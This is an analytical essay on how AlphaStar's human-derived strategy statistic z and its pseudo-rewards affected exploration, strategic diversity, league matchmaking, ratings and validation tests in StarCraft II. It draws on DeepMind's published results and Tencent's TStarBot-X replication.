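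The supply reward has the advantage over AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards of keeping the game zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Two AlphaStar agents could both earn pseudo-rewards by matching their targets in the same game. This weakens the theoretical case for the training method, because the proof that fictitious self-play converges to an equilibrium (a mixture of strategies that no opponent can exploit) applies to two-player zero-sum games.

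### When is it worth losing more games?

Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games if it ignores *z* and 50% if it follows *z*. If there are no draws, a win probability of *p* gives an expected outcome reward of 2*p* − 1, which is 0.2 for ignoring *z* and 0 for following it. Following *z* is therefore the better choice only if it adds more than 0.2 in weighted pseudo-reward.

Suppose the agent earns 8 of a possible 20 build-order points if it ignores *z* and 18 if it follows *z*. The outcome reward has a weight of 1, and the build-order reward is active. These invented numbers illustrate how the best choice depends on how the rewards are weighted.

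| Weight of each build-order point | Total for ignoring *z* | Total for following *z* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 | 0 + 0.18 = 0.18 | Ignore *z* |
| 0.02 | 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 | 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 0.2 + 0.40 = 0.60 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 | Follow *z* |

The 25% activation rule could change this result considerably. Vinyals and colleagues do not list which pseudo-rewards are active among the agent's observations. If the agent cannot tell, it loses 0.2 in every game by following *z* but gains the extra 10 points in only a quarter of them. The break-even weight then rises from 0.02 to 0.08. Switching the rewards off in most games therefore weakens them on average and also gives the agent games in which only the result counts.

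Discounting would make a win count for little at the start of the game compared with pseudo-rewards for the first few buildings. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 3,000 steps away is worth only about 5% of its full value. DeepMind did not discount the outcome reward, and *TStarBot-X* did not discount any of its rewards.

This trade-off applies only when the agent has a *z* to follow. Without one, it can't gain pseudo-rewards by playing a weaker strategy. AlphaStar played without a *z* on the public ladder, but the same network was trained both with and without one, so behavior it learned while following *z* could carry over. The KL penalty also applied in both cases, so even training without a *z* did not optimize only for winning.

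## Why would matching human strategies help exploration and diversity?

DeepMind expected the pseudo-rewards to help with exploration and diversity, so it accepted that they could make an agent win less often. An agent explores when it reaches strategies it would otherwise never try. To stay diverse, it must also keep practising many strategies once one of them is winning. An agent can explore without staying diverse, for example by learning to use warships and then dropping them because ground soldiers win more games.

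### Why trial and error gets stuck

Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the exploration problem with the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it controls them badly and loses more often. Reinforcement learning then makes it less likely to build aircraft, so it stops building them before it has practised enough to use them well. The agent is very unlikely to build aircraft and control them skilfully by chance, because that takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

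Choi's thesis gives the more detailed example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can harass an opponent with weak defences. The player has to scout the opponent, construct the necessary buildings, produce the Banshee, research Cloak to make it invisible, and then move, cloak and retreat it at the right times. Choi argues that the strategy is worse than useless if any part is missing, so an agent must discover all of it at once.

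Suppose each of these five parts happens by chance in 5% of games, independently of the others. All five then occur together in

0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0000003

of games, or about one in 3.2 million. By the time the agent gets that lucky, it will have tried many incomplete versions and learned from the losses to avoid them.

A *z* from a human's Banshee game covers three of the parts: the buildings, the Banshee and the Cloak upgrade. An agent that follows it has to get only the scouting and the handling right by chance, and it gets both right in 0.05<sup>2</sup> of games, or one in 400.

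The pseudo-reward also changes what the agent learns from its early failures. In a hypothetical example, an agent wins 60% of its games with ground units, for an average outcome reward of 0.2. Its target strategy includes aircraft, and it earns a pseudo-reward of 0.7 for building them and nothing otherwise.

| Skill with aircraft | Win rate with aircraft | Outcome reward | Outcome plus pseudo-reward |
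|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fair | 45% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Good | 70% | 0.4 | 1.1 |

An agent rewarded only for the outcome does better with ground units until it becomes good with aircraft, and it never does because it stops practising with them. With the pseudo-reward, building aircraft earns reward from the start, so the agent keeps practising. Once it is good with aircraft, it wins more games with them than with ground units, so it has a reason to keep using them without the extra reward.

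To get the agent through the dip, the pseudo-reward must exceed 0.6, the initial gap between ground units and aircraft. But it is active in only 25% of games, so if the agent can't tell which games those are, a pseudo-reward of 0.7 averages only 0.175.

Imitation training makes the dip shallower. Vinyals and colleagues report that the supervised agents could already build every unit, so AlphaStar could build aircraft when it started reinforcement learning. If it won 55% of its first games with aircraft, the gap would be only 0.1, and an average pseudo-reward of 0.175 would exceed it. The reward therefore works best for strategies the agent can already play fairly well.

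The argument for human data is stronger for advanced strategies with many parts, such as the Banshee attack, than for learning StarCraft II at all. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that a system without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies, but an early version of AlphaStar had already beaten the built-in opponents with basic strategies learned through self-play alone.

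### What DeepMind tried before

DeepMind had tested simpler rewards two years earlier, when it and Blizzard released software that lets programs play the game. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, trained agents without human replays to play Terran against the easiest built-in opponent, using three network designs and two rewards.

None of the agents that received only the outcome reward found a workable strategy. The most successful one lifted its Terran buildings off the ground and moved them out of the enemy's reach, which made it hard for the opponent to win before the game was declared a draw at 30 minutes. This helped the agent avoid losing but brought it no closer to winning.

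The other agents were rewarded for changes in Blizzard's game score, which adds up a player's unspent resources, completed research, and surviving units and buildings. Mining raises the score and losing units lowers it, while spending resources leaves it unchanged. Most of these agents learned to keep their first workers mining and build nothing. Extra workers would have increased their income later, but producing one brought no immediate reward.

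Agents trained on either the outcome reward or the score never won a game. The outcome reward gave them too little feedback. The score gave them plenty, but they could raise it without really playing the game. A target taken from a human replay partly avoids both problems. The agent can earn reward for its first few buildings, long before the game ends, but it can't match a human's build order by mining alone.

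By January 2019, AlphaStar's training began with imitation, and its agents no longer needed an extra reward to play sensibly. Most then learned only from wins and losses. DeepMind gave some agents additional objectives "to encourage diversity in the league", such as beating one particular competitor or building more of a certain unit. It could also change these objectives during training.

One agent received 1 point for an ordinary win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor, a Protoss machine that fires a slow but powerful explosive charge. If a loss scored −1, as in the final version, an agent that won 60% of its games without Disruptors would earn a higher average score by building them, as long as it still won more than 40%.

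The agent received the Disruptor bonus only if it built a Disruptor and won the game. Because the bonus came at the end of the game, it gave the agent no early feedback on how to reach a Disruptor, so it was better suited to keeping a strategy in use than to discovering one.

It also required a person to choose the unit. The later version instead used targets from replays, which describe whole combinations of buildings and units that a human had used together.

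### Practising more than one strategy

In the January system, much of the variety came from differences between agents. DeepMind selected several agents from the league to play professionals, and each played one game. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, the robotics researcher Alex Irpan (2019) thought this suited StarCraft. He suspected that training a single agent to represent all the strategies could become unstable, and that keeping a group of agents was much easier.

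The October version nevertheless put many strategies into one network for each race. According to DeepMind's post, this is dangerous because some strategies are easier to improve than others, and an agent trained only to win concentrates on the easier ones. The strategies it neglects then seem less and less effective, which gives it even less reason to use them.

An agent might initially win half its games whether it uses ground units or aircraft. If its ground play improves faster, it will choose ground units more often, and its aircraft play will get less practice while its opponents keep improving. Its win rate with aircraft might soon fall to 40%, even if aircraft would have become its best strategy with equal practice.

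Drawing a new *z* for each game interrupts this process because the agent's win rate doesn't affect the draw. If aircraft appear in 20% of the replays, about 20% of the targets include aircraft throughout training. The pseudo-reward encourages the agent to follow those targets even when it currently wins more often with ground units.

This kind of practice is useful even for strategies that a main agent will rarely choose. Main agents often play one another, so when one follows varied targets, the others face varied strategies. In the January league, early agents favoured risky rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templar, which are invisible Protoss soldiers, but later agents discarded them. People on the public ladder still use such rushes, so an agent that no longer meets them in training could forget how to defend against them.

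Sampling from replays preserves both the variety of human strategies and their relative frequency, so a strategy that appears in one replay in a thousand will supply only about one target in a thousand, however promising it is. The sampling also doesn't depend on what the opponent will do, so it gives the agent practice at carrying out strategies but doesn't teach it when to choose them.

### How targets could help an agent play without one

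Practice with targets could still help AlphaStar on the public ladder, where it had no *z*, because the same network weights controlled its play with and without targets. To use Void Rays well, an agent has to choose what to attack, keep its ships together and retreat from danger. Most of this is the same whether it built the ships to match a human replay or chose them on its own.

Training without a *z* could then teach the agent when to use these skills. In the earlier example, the agent starts with a 30% win rate with aircraft and gives them up. If it has practised with targets until it wins 70% of its games with aircraft, it only has to try them occasionally in games without a *z* to find that they win more often than ground units. The outcome reward alone then reinforces their use.

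This transfer is plausible but not guaranteed. The network could learn to build aircraft when the target includes them but almost never build them when *z* is zero. It could still learn to defend against aircraft, because it would face them whenever an opposing main agent's target included them.

### What each part contributes

Liu counts three uses of human data in AlphaStar: imitation training, the reward for matching *z*, and the KL penalty. The network also takes *z* as an input, which has a different effect from the reward for matching it.

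Conditioning on *z* lets one network play different strategies without blending them. Because *z* stays the same all game, the agent's successive choices can follow one human's plan instead of a mixture of many. This makes exploration more coherent than it would be if the agent made each choice separately at random.

But conditioning alone gives the agent no lasting reason to follow the target *z*. If ignoring *z* wins more games, reinforcement learning will gradually train the network to ignore it, and every target will then lead to much the same play. The pseudo-reward counteracts this by making it worthwhile to follow the target even when the agent wins fewer games as a result.

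The KL penalty works on individual actions, so unlike the pseudo-reward it also covers the control of units in battle. In a common form, the penalty at each step is

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

where *p* is the supervised policy's probability of each action and *q* is the agent's. Suppose the supervised policy would build a Stargate 10% of the time at some point in the game. If the agent does so only 1% of the time, the penalty is about 0.14, and at 0.1% it rises to about 0.37. The agent therefore pays more as it comes closer to ruling out the Stargate altogether.

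This keeps human choices available to the agent but may not preserve a whole strategy. The choice between a Stargate and another building matters at only a few of the thousands of steps in a game. An agent could stop building aircraft, incur the penalty at those steps, and play like a human everywhere else. The pseudo-reward addresses this problem more directly because it depends on what the agent builds over the game.

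The pseudo-rewards and the penalty could also overlap. The supervised policy can take *z* as an input too, so if DeepMind gave it the same *z* when computing the penalty, the penalty would itself push the agent to follow the target. Vinyals and colleagues do not specify whether DeepMind did this.

### Does the reward discourage new tactics?

Liu accepts that the reward for matching *z* improved AlphaStar's learning, but objects that it encourages the agent to imitate a human instead of looking for new tactics. He criticises the KL penalty on similar grounds, though he credits it with stabilising training. He compares AlphaStar with DeepMind's Go programs. The first AlphaGo learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero later beat it without using any.

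This criticism depends on what counts as exploration. The targets help an agent reach strategies that are new to it, but they all come from games humans have played. An agent that tries an opening no human has used while following a *z* will usually lose some pseudo-reward, because that opening never appears as a target. Liu is therefore right that the reward does nothing to encourage strategies that would be new to people.

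AlphaStar still had some room to find new strategies. It was free to choose its own strategy in games without a target, and even with one it could experiment with scouting, the timing of attacks and the control of its army. After losing to the January version, Dario Wünsch said he had seen it use strategies he hadn't thought of before. That version had also started from human play, and a term in its training kept it close to that play, so these methods don't rule out new ideas. But it did not use targets from replays, so his experience is only weak evidence about the effect of the *z* reward. Liu found the final version's strategies "dull".

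DeepMind kept AlphaStar close to human play because it would have to face humans. Vinyals and colleagues wanted "robust behaviour against likely human play", and they warn that strategies found through self-play may not work against people. Agents that train only against one another can become very good at countering habits that no human has, yet never face a common human opening.

In theory, an agent could become robust without human data, because no opponent could exploit it if self-play reached an equilibrium. AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play can be enough in Go, where players see the whole board, but StarCraft II players have to prepare for openings they may not see in time. The game also allows so many actions that no league could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible strategies. DeepMind used human games to direct that limited practice toward the strategies AlphaStar was most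 likely to meet, although this weakened its search for strategies that nobody had played.

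## Did the human statistics make agents stronger and more varied?

DeepMind's agents became stronger when the team added *z* to their training, but the evidence that *z* also made them more varied is much weaker. On the public ladder, where AlphaStar had no *z* and chose its own strategy, its Protoss and Zerg agents opened nearly the same way every game.

### The test of human data

Vinyals and colleagues compared five Protoss agents that used different amounts of human data.

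| Agent | Training | Elo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | Reinforcement learning from scratch | 149 | |
| Supervised | Imitation only | 936 | +787 |
| Human initialisation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 | +84 |
| KL penalty added | As above, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | +380 |
| *z* added | As above, with *z* | 1,540 | +140 |

The team used the same reduced setup as in its exploiter test, with only Protoss agents and one map, Kairos Junction. This league had main agents but no exploiters, and the agents split their games evenly between self-play and PFSP. Training stopped after 10<sup>10</sup> steps. That is about 5% of the full 44-day run, in which each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, or roughly 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> in total.

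Imitation made the largest difference. The agent without human data was rated below even the "very easy" built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418. That agent's exact rating means little, because DeepMind calculated it from games against much stronger agents, and the agent presumably lost almost all of those games.

Reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to the supervised agent, which was trained on human data. Adding the KL penalty raised the gain to 464 points, and adding *z* as well raised it to 604, so *z* accounted for just under a quarter of the total gain. Vinyals and colleagues call their use of human data "critical", which describes imitation and the KL penalty better than it describes *z*.

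Still, 140 points is a substantial gain compared with the results of DeepMind's other tests. Each kind of exploiter added about as much, and letting the agent act twice as often lowered its rating by 129. Vinyals and colleagues did not expect this drop. They suggest that the faster agents may have worked on controlling their units more precisely instead of learning varied strategies. If so, variety itself makes an agent stronger, but they did not test this explanation.

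### What is a 140-point lead worth?

The article's two formulas for turning ratings into win rates disagree, as they do for larger leads. For 140 points, the logistic formula gives

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−140/400</sup>) ≈ 0.59

and the approximation from the normal curve gives

Φ(140/400) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Vinyals and colleagues print the same two formulas in the journal and in the free copy that DeepMind released, so the journal's typesetting did not cause the mismatch.

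The usual chess formula uses 10 instead of *e* and gives 69%. Another DeepMind measurement suggests that the team may have used this formula. The supervised agent was rated 333 points above the elite built-in opponent, and DeepMind separately reported how often a supervised agent beat that opponent in Protoss mirror games.

| Formula | Win rate with a 140-point lead | Win rate with a 333-point lead |
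|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as printed | 59% | 70% |
| Normal curve, as printed | 64% | 80% |
| Usual chess formula | 69% | 87% |

The reported win rate was 87%, exactly what the chess rating formula predicts. But the win rate rose to 96% after the last stage of imitation training, and the article doesn't identify which of the two agents had the 936 rating. Also, a rating calculated from games against many opponents may not exactly predict the win rate against one of them.

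By any of these formulas, the agent trained with *z* would beat the agent trained without it in about six or seven games out of ten, a clear but modest advantage.

Luck in the test games cannot explain the gap, because DeepMind played 11,000 games to estimate each rating, enough to keep the error from chance to about 10 or 20 points. Luck in training is harder to rule out. Two runs with identical settings can produce agents of different strength, and Vinyals and colleagues give a single rating for each setting, with no range across repeated runs.

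### How much of the gain came from the rewards?

The last step in the comparison, labeled "Statistics *z*", presumably covers both giving the agent *z* as an input and giving it pseudo-rewards for matching *z*. To separate the effects of these two changes, DeepMind would have needed a sixth agent that received *z* but no pseudo-rewards for matching it.

If that agent had scored 1,500, the input would account for 100 of the 140 points and the rewards for 40. If it had scored 1,400, the rewards would account for all of the gain. It could also have scored above 1,540, because pseudo-rewards can make an agent win less often. The published result fits all three cases.

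The order of the steps also matters, because DeepMind added *z* to an agent that already had the KL penalty, and both keep an agent close to human play. Without the penalty, *z* might have added much more than 140 points, since it would have been the only thing preserving human strategies during reinforcement learning. It might also have added less, if an agent needs the penalty to retain the ability to carry out the strategies in its targets.

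DeepMind's choice of test opponents may have favoured the agent with *z*. The 57 opponents were 17 validation agents, each trained to follow one hand-picked *z*, plus 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. Main agents also train with *z*, so 37 of the opponents had learned from human targets. The agent with *z* had practised against copies of itself that were following such targets, which made its training more like the test.

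An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent trained without *z* wins 70% of its games against every opponent. Training with *z* raises this to 90% against the 17 validation agents and changes nothing else. The overall win rate rises to

(40 × 0.70 + 17 × 0.90)/57 ≈ 0.76

Raising a win rate from 70% to 76% against the same average opponent adds about 120 points under the printed logistic formula. An agent that improved only against hand-picked human strategies could therefore appear to have improved almost as much as DeepMind's agent did.

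Opponents with human openings were a sensible test because AlphaStar was going to play people. But the result is weaker evidence that *z* would help against strategies that no human uses.

Vinyals and colleagues also don't report whether the agent had a *z* to follow during the test games. If it did, it may sometimes have followed a poor target and lost games it could have won. If it didn't, the 140 points would show that training with targets also helps an agent play without them, which is what AlphaStar needed on the ladder.

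It is hard to know whether *z* was worth more or less in the full league. Exploiters introduce unusual strategies, which could make human targets less necessary. But a run almost 20 times as long also gives an agent more time to abandon strategies that *z* would have kept in use. DeepMind did not report a full-length run without *z*, so AlphaStar's high ladder rating does not show how much *z* contributed.

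### Did the agents keep building different units?

All five ratings measure strength, so an agent with one excellent strategy could get the same rating as an agent with ten good ones. DeepMind studied variety by looking at what its agents built.

One chart compares the units that the Protoss agent built in multiple games against itself before and after reinforcement learning. Vinyals and colleagues note that the supervised agent could build every unit and that its play differed from game to game, but they do not say either of these things about the final agent.

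Even a detailed count from those games would be weak evidence about the effect of *z*. The two agents differ by 44 days of league training, which included *z*, the KL penalty, the exploiters and the outcome reward. If the final agent built fewer kinds of unit, *z* might still have prevented a larger drop in variety. A fair comparison would need a second final agent trained the same way but without *z*.

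Another chart plots the average number of each of 17 Protoss units that the agents built over the 44 days of training. The mix changed during that time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign of "a diverse strategic progression". But a changing mix doesn't show that the agents' strategies were varied at any one time. The mix would also change if an agent used only Stalkers in the first week and only Zealots in the second, even though it had just one strategy at a time.

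Average unit counts can also be the same for agents that vary their armies and agents that don't. Suppose one agent builds 10 Zealots and 10 Stalkers in every game, while another builds 20 Zealots in half its games and 20 Stalkers in the rest. Both average 10 of each, but only the second changes its army from game to game.

The same chart shows that the exploiters moved rapidly between different mixes of units, while the main agents, which followed *z*, did not. This isn't necessarily evidence against *z*, because main agents also differed from exploiters in other ways. They never returned to the supervised policy, and they had to be strong against everyone, so a sudden change of army would usually have lost them games. Following *z* could also have kept their average mix of units steady from week to week, even if they played a different strategy every game, because each new target came from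 the same collection of human games.

### What did AlphaStar play on the ladder?

The public ladder provides more direct evidence because DeepMind released the replays. Liu went through all 90 games the final agents played and noted the opening in each.

In all 27 games in which Liu could identify an opening, the Protoss agent attacked the opponent's workers with Adepts, which are ground soldiers, and then with Oracles, which are aircraft. The Zerg agent built a second base and then Ravagers, a kind of mobile artillery, in 28 of its 30 games. In the other two, it followed the second base with Zerglings, which are small, fast and cheap.

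The agent's Terran play varied more. In 21 of 30 games, the agent built a second base and then Hellions, which are fast vehicles. It sometimes then added Banshees or Liberators, which are both aircraft. In the remaining games, it left out the Hellions or first built a Bunker, a defensive building that shelters soldiers. Liu's table lists nine different Terran sequences in all.

Liu contrasts these strategies with a 2019 professional final in which the player Classic used six different tactics in six games. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaStar, because finalists know their opponent and can prepare for a repeated strategy. AlphaStar played anonymously, so it lost little by being predictable.

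Liu's labels also cover only the broad outline of an opening and omit some adjustments, such as whether the Protoss agent built a second base before its first attack. It did so in 14 of the 15 identified games against Terran or Zerg, but in none of the 12 against Protoss. Its armies also became more varied after the opening. Liu's notes on individual games mention Disruptors, Immortals, Phoenixes and Dark Templar, none of which appear in the opening labels.

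AlphaStar had no *z* in these games, and it did not use many openings even though it had trained with many human targets. It may still have been able to play the others, since an agent without a target has reason to use whatever wins most often, and that may be a single opening.

DeepMind also hoped that human data would prepare AlphaStar for the strategies people use, but the replays show a weakness against one of them. Liu's notes describe nine games in which the opponent used Photon Cannons to attack AlphaStar or block its expansion early on. AlphaStar lost seven of them, compared with 29 of its 90 games overall. In one loss, the opponent hid a Cannon behind other buildings. AlphaStar's workers split up to attack several buildings and failed to destroy the Cannon before it was finished.

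Using *z* in training did not make AlphaStar's agents reliable against cannon rushes, even though these are a well-known human strategy and one of DeepMind's hand-picked validation targets was a cannon rush. Nine games are a small sample, however, and players who try this attack may be unusually good at it.

### The Zerg mirror games

*TStarBot-X* reports less variety when AlphaStar played Zerg against Zerg. Tencent's researchers counted AlphaStar's units in replays of these games and found only four kinds: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. A Roach is a sturdy ground unit that can turn into a Ravager, and a Queen mainly defends and supports a base. A few other kinds appeared in games against Terran and Protoss.

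The paper names 15 Zerg units that are common in human games. Players can produce five of them from the basic Zerg base, but must upgrade the base once or twice to produce the other ten. The four units AlphaStar used in these games all belong to the basic group.

The researchers suggest that it is hard to explore and to keep several strategies in one network when Zerg plays Zerg. They also suggest that training all three races together helped, since AlphaStar used more kinds of units against Terran and Protoss. They add that the counts might reflect the mix of games in AlphaStar's training.

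The sample is very small. The final Zerg agent played six mirror games on the ladder. DeepMind also released replays by two earlier versions of AlphaStar, and *TStarBot-X* doesn't specify whether its count includes them. If it does, the sample is larger, but some of the games come from agents that had not finished training.

The six games also seem to have been short. In Liu's tables, AlphaStar averaged about 540 operations per game in these six, compared with 963 across all 30 Zerg games, although it acted at about the same rate. Advanced units take time to reach, so a player who wins quickly will build fewer kinds of unit, however many strategies they know.

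AlphaStar won five of the six Zerg mirror games. Its estimated rating in them was 6,500 MMR, compared with 5,835 for Zerg overall. Six games are too few to estimate a rating precisely, but there is no sign that AlphaStar's narrow choice of units hurt it against these opponents.

### A small copy that settled on one attack

Before developing its own method, Tencent's team tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale. The team trained one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. As in AlphaStar, the main agent received *z* and could earn pseudo-rewards for matching it.

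The main agent kept getting stronger, but it did not stay varied. The team repeated the experiment several times, and each time the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. The rest of the league also produced few kinds of unit and upgrade. The researchers suspect that the agents explored too little.

This is the clearest evidence that *z* and its pseudo-rewards are not enough to keep an agent varied. They may still have some effect. The team did not report a copy trained without them, and such a copy might have settled on one attack even sooner.

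The experiment was also much smaller than AlphaStar's. The league produced training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30. The gap was narrower for the main agent, which had a third of the graphics processors used for learning. At the reported speeds, it could learn from about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps in a week, which is 40% of the length of DeepMind's test of human data and about 2% of AlphaStar's full run. With more training, the agent might have discovered strategies that beat its early attacks.

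It also started out weaker. Its network had 20 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with AlphaStar's 139 million. The supervised agent lost some games to human players in Platinum, while AlphaStar's reached Diamond, the next league up. An agent that plays advanced strategies badly loses more games by following a target that requires them, so the same pseudo-reward may not have been large enough to keep it practising them.

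The choice of game also made variety harder to achieve. The agents trained on one map, playing only Zerg against Zerg, and the researchers note that this reduces the chance of finding new strategies. The targets came from only 174 human examples. AlphaStar's league had three races and four maps, so its agents faced a much wider range of situations.

Tencent's later league did produce a more varied main agent. The researchers tested it without a *z*, in 100 games against each of several specialised opponents. It made many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and more Overseers, which can detect invisible units, against Lurkers, which attack while hidden underground. Against rushes of Zerglings and Banelings, which explode on contact, the agent built the same units.

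When it played itself, however, this agent preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers, which are three of the four units AlphaStar used in its own Zerg mirror games. An agent can therefore look narrow against one kind of opponent and still have other strategies available, so AlphaStar's unit counts are weaker evidence of limited variety than they first appear.

The improvement probably didn't come from *z*, since the main agent in the failed copy had used it too. The new league had a wider range of exploiters, some of which began by imitating players who favoured a particular unit or strategy. The team also wrote rules that encouraged certain responses, such as preparing to make Hydralisks after seeing enemy aircraft. Some of the variety in the tests was therefore built in by hand.

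*z* may have contributed to variety more directly when the agent played people. In about half of those games, the researchers gave it a *z* from one of 25 human examples, and in the rest it had none. One comment from the Grandmaster players was that "it can play with diverse strategies across matches". The paper doesn't separate the games with a *z* from those without, so some of the variety these players saw may have come from the targets the researchers supplied.

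## How did the pseudo-rewards affect the league's ratings and tests?

AlphaStar's league rated agents only on wins and losses, so matching a human build order did not directly affect an agent's rating. But following *z* could change how often a main agent won, so the pseudo-rewards could still affect its rating and which opponents it faced next. DeepMind also used *z* to create some of the test opponents.

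### Which games counted?

PFSP chooses opponents based on the learning agent's chance of beating each one, and Elo ratings come from the same kind of win rates. If a main agent matches all 20 items of its target build order and then loses, it may have earned most of the available pseudo-reward, but its win rate falls as much as after any other loss.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues agree with *TStarBot-X* that AlphaStar's exploiters trained without a *z*. Main agents trained both with and without one, so their win rate against an exploiter could be an average over two quite different ways of playing.

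Whether AlphaStar's payoff matrix contained such averages depends on which games DeepMind used to fill it. Vinyals and colleagues report that separate machines called evaluators played extra games to "supplement" its estimates, so the estimates must also have had another source, most likely the training games. The system diagram in DeepMind's free copy of the article fits this reading, since it has two labels for game outcomes, apparently one for the evaluators and one for the machines that ran the training games.

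If so, the matrix included games with and without a *z*, because main agents trained on both. The article doesn't give the proportion of each, or the *z* setting in the evaluators' games.

Tencent's team was more explicit about its own league in *TStarBot-X*. The researchers took half of the 583 agents from their 57-day run and had every pair play 100 games, about 4 million in all. These games used the same *z* settings as training, so a main agent's win rate was an average over the mixture of targets it had trained with.

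### How a mixture could mislead the matchmaking

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a main agent plays 10% of its games against a certain exploiter without a *z* and wins 80% of them. It has a *z* in the other 90% and wins 60% of those. Its overall win rate is

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.62

The PFSP formula (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> gives the exploiter a weight of 0.144. The weight would be 0.04 if the league counted only the games without a *z*. The table also assumes that the league has one other frozen player, which the main agent beats 60% of the time with or without a *z*. The last column uses the logistic formula that Vinyals and colleagues published.

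| Games counted | Win rate against the exploiter | PFSP weight | Share of games against the exploiter | Elo lead over the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without *z* only | 80% | 0.04 | 20% | 555 |
| Both, mixed | 62% | 0.144 | 47% | 196 |
| With *z* only | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 162 |

The extra games against the exploiter may still be useful, because the main agent has a target in most of its training games, and the exploiter is a difficult opponent in those games. But DeepMind tested its main agents on the ladder without a *z*. When this agent plays that way, it already beats the exploiter four times out of five, yet it spends almost half its practice on that opponent.

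The opposite error would be more harmful. Without a *z*, an agent may rely on a single opening, which an exploiter can learn to counter. Suppose the agent wins 30% of its games against that exploiter without a *z*, and 70% when its targets vary. The mixed win rate is 66%, which gives the exploiter a weight of about 0.12. Counting only the games without a *z* would give it 0.49. The exploiter would be rated as fairly easy to beat, even though it had found a weakness that a human could also use. This is a realistic risk because AlphaStar's Protoss and Zerg openings varied so little on the ladder.

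The mixture could also affect when exploiters joined the league. A main exploiter could join, and then reset, once it won over 70% of its games against the main agents. Suppose it wins 60% of its games against main agents without a *z* and 75% against main agents following one. With the same 10% and 90% split, it wins 73.5% overall, so it can join the league and reset. With more training, it might also have learned to exploit the main agents when they played without a *z*.

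Comparisons between main agents are safer, because both sides presumably had targets in a similar share of games. DeepMind's evidence that the league kept progressing relies heavily on such comparisons. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit, and found that recent players had most of the weight. For example, one main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it.

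A handicap that affected all main agents equally would not produce this pattern. However, newer agents might have ranked higher partly because they had got better at following targets, which would not help them on the ladder. DeepMind analysed the league using around 130 million games, so chance had little effect on the results as a whole. But playing more games does not separate play with targets from play without them.

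### The 17 validation agents

DeepMind also tested its main agents against the 17 validation agents, which it kept out of the league. The validation agents' hand-picked strategies included a cannon rush and early flying units. These agents trained among main agents only. All 17 presumably played Protoss, since DeepMind also used them as opponents in its Protoss-only ablations. If so, the main agents faced no comparable test against Terran or Zerg strategies.

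Vinyals and colleagues give contradictory accounts of the results. In the chart's caption, they define the plotted value as the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and say that it rose steadily. Taken literally, this means the main agents got worse. But in the main text they report that the main agents did better against the validation agents over time, and the chart's vertical axis is labelled as the percentage of validation strategies beaten.

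The caption almost certainly reverses the two sides, since it describes the rise as evidence of robustness, which makes sense only if the main agents were winning. The same wording appears in DeepMind's free copy and in the list of figures in Choi's thesis.

On the corrected reading, a main agent "beat" a validation agent if it won more than 80 of their 160 games. This measures how many strategies the agent could handle, but not how well. For example, an agent that wins 90 of 160 games against every validation agent scores 100%, although it loses 44% of its games. If it instead wins every game against 14 of them and 70 games against each of the other three, it scores 82%, although it loses 10% of its games.

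The measure suits DeepMind's aim of finding agents without obvious weaknesses, because an agent can't offset a loss to one strategy with lopsided wins against the others. But it is imprecise when two players are closely matched. An agent has about a 47% chance of winning more than 80 games against an equally strong opponent, and each of the 17 results moves the score by about six percentage points.

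A steady rise over 44 days is good evidence that the main agents improved against opponents they had not trained with, but weaker evidence that they became more robust. The validation agents presumably stayed fixed, so a main agent could have overtaken them just by running its economy better and controlling its units more precisely.

The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as another sign of robustness. This evidence doesn't depend on which human strategies DeepMind picked, because the exploiters had no *z*. But the exploiters might have done worse because they kept restarting while the main agents kept getting stronger, which left them too little time to catch up and may have left real weaknesses undiscovered. Tencent's researchers noticed in AlphaStar's payoff matrix that the main exploiters could rarely catch up later in training, and argued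 that DeepMind should have used that computing power elsewhere.

### Testing with the statistic used in training

The main agents may have seen strategies very similar to the validation strategies, which Vinyals and colleagues call "unseen". DeepMind kept the validation agents out of the league, but the article doesn't mention keeping their *z*'s out of the training targets. If the cannon-rush *z* was among those targets, main agents would have practised carrying out the rush themselves and defending against it whenever another main agent drew that target.

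Using *z* for both purposes has another drawback, which would remain even if DeepMind had kept the 17 targets separate. The validation agents could differ in any way that *z* records, but DeepMind did not deliberately vary anything else. For example, *z* contains no times, so two human attacks can have the same *z* even if one arrives after four minutes and the other after seven. If the validation agent always attacks after seven minutes, a main agent can pass the test without being able to stop the earlier attack.

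The cannon rush may have a similar problem. If *z* didn't record locations, a validation agent could match its target by building Photon Cannons in its own base. Imitation training makes this less likely, since the network had learned from people who built the cannons near the enemy. But DeepMind did not report how closely the validation agents followed their strategies, so readers can't tell how good the cannon rushes against the main agents were.

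For a stricter test, DeepMind could have removed a whole family of strategies from the training targets, such as every *z* with early Photon Cannons, and then tested the main agents against those strategies. It could also have used opponents chosen for their timing or building placement.

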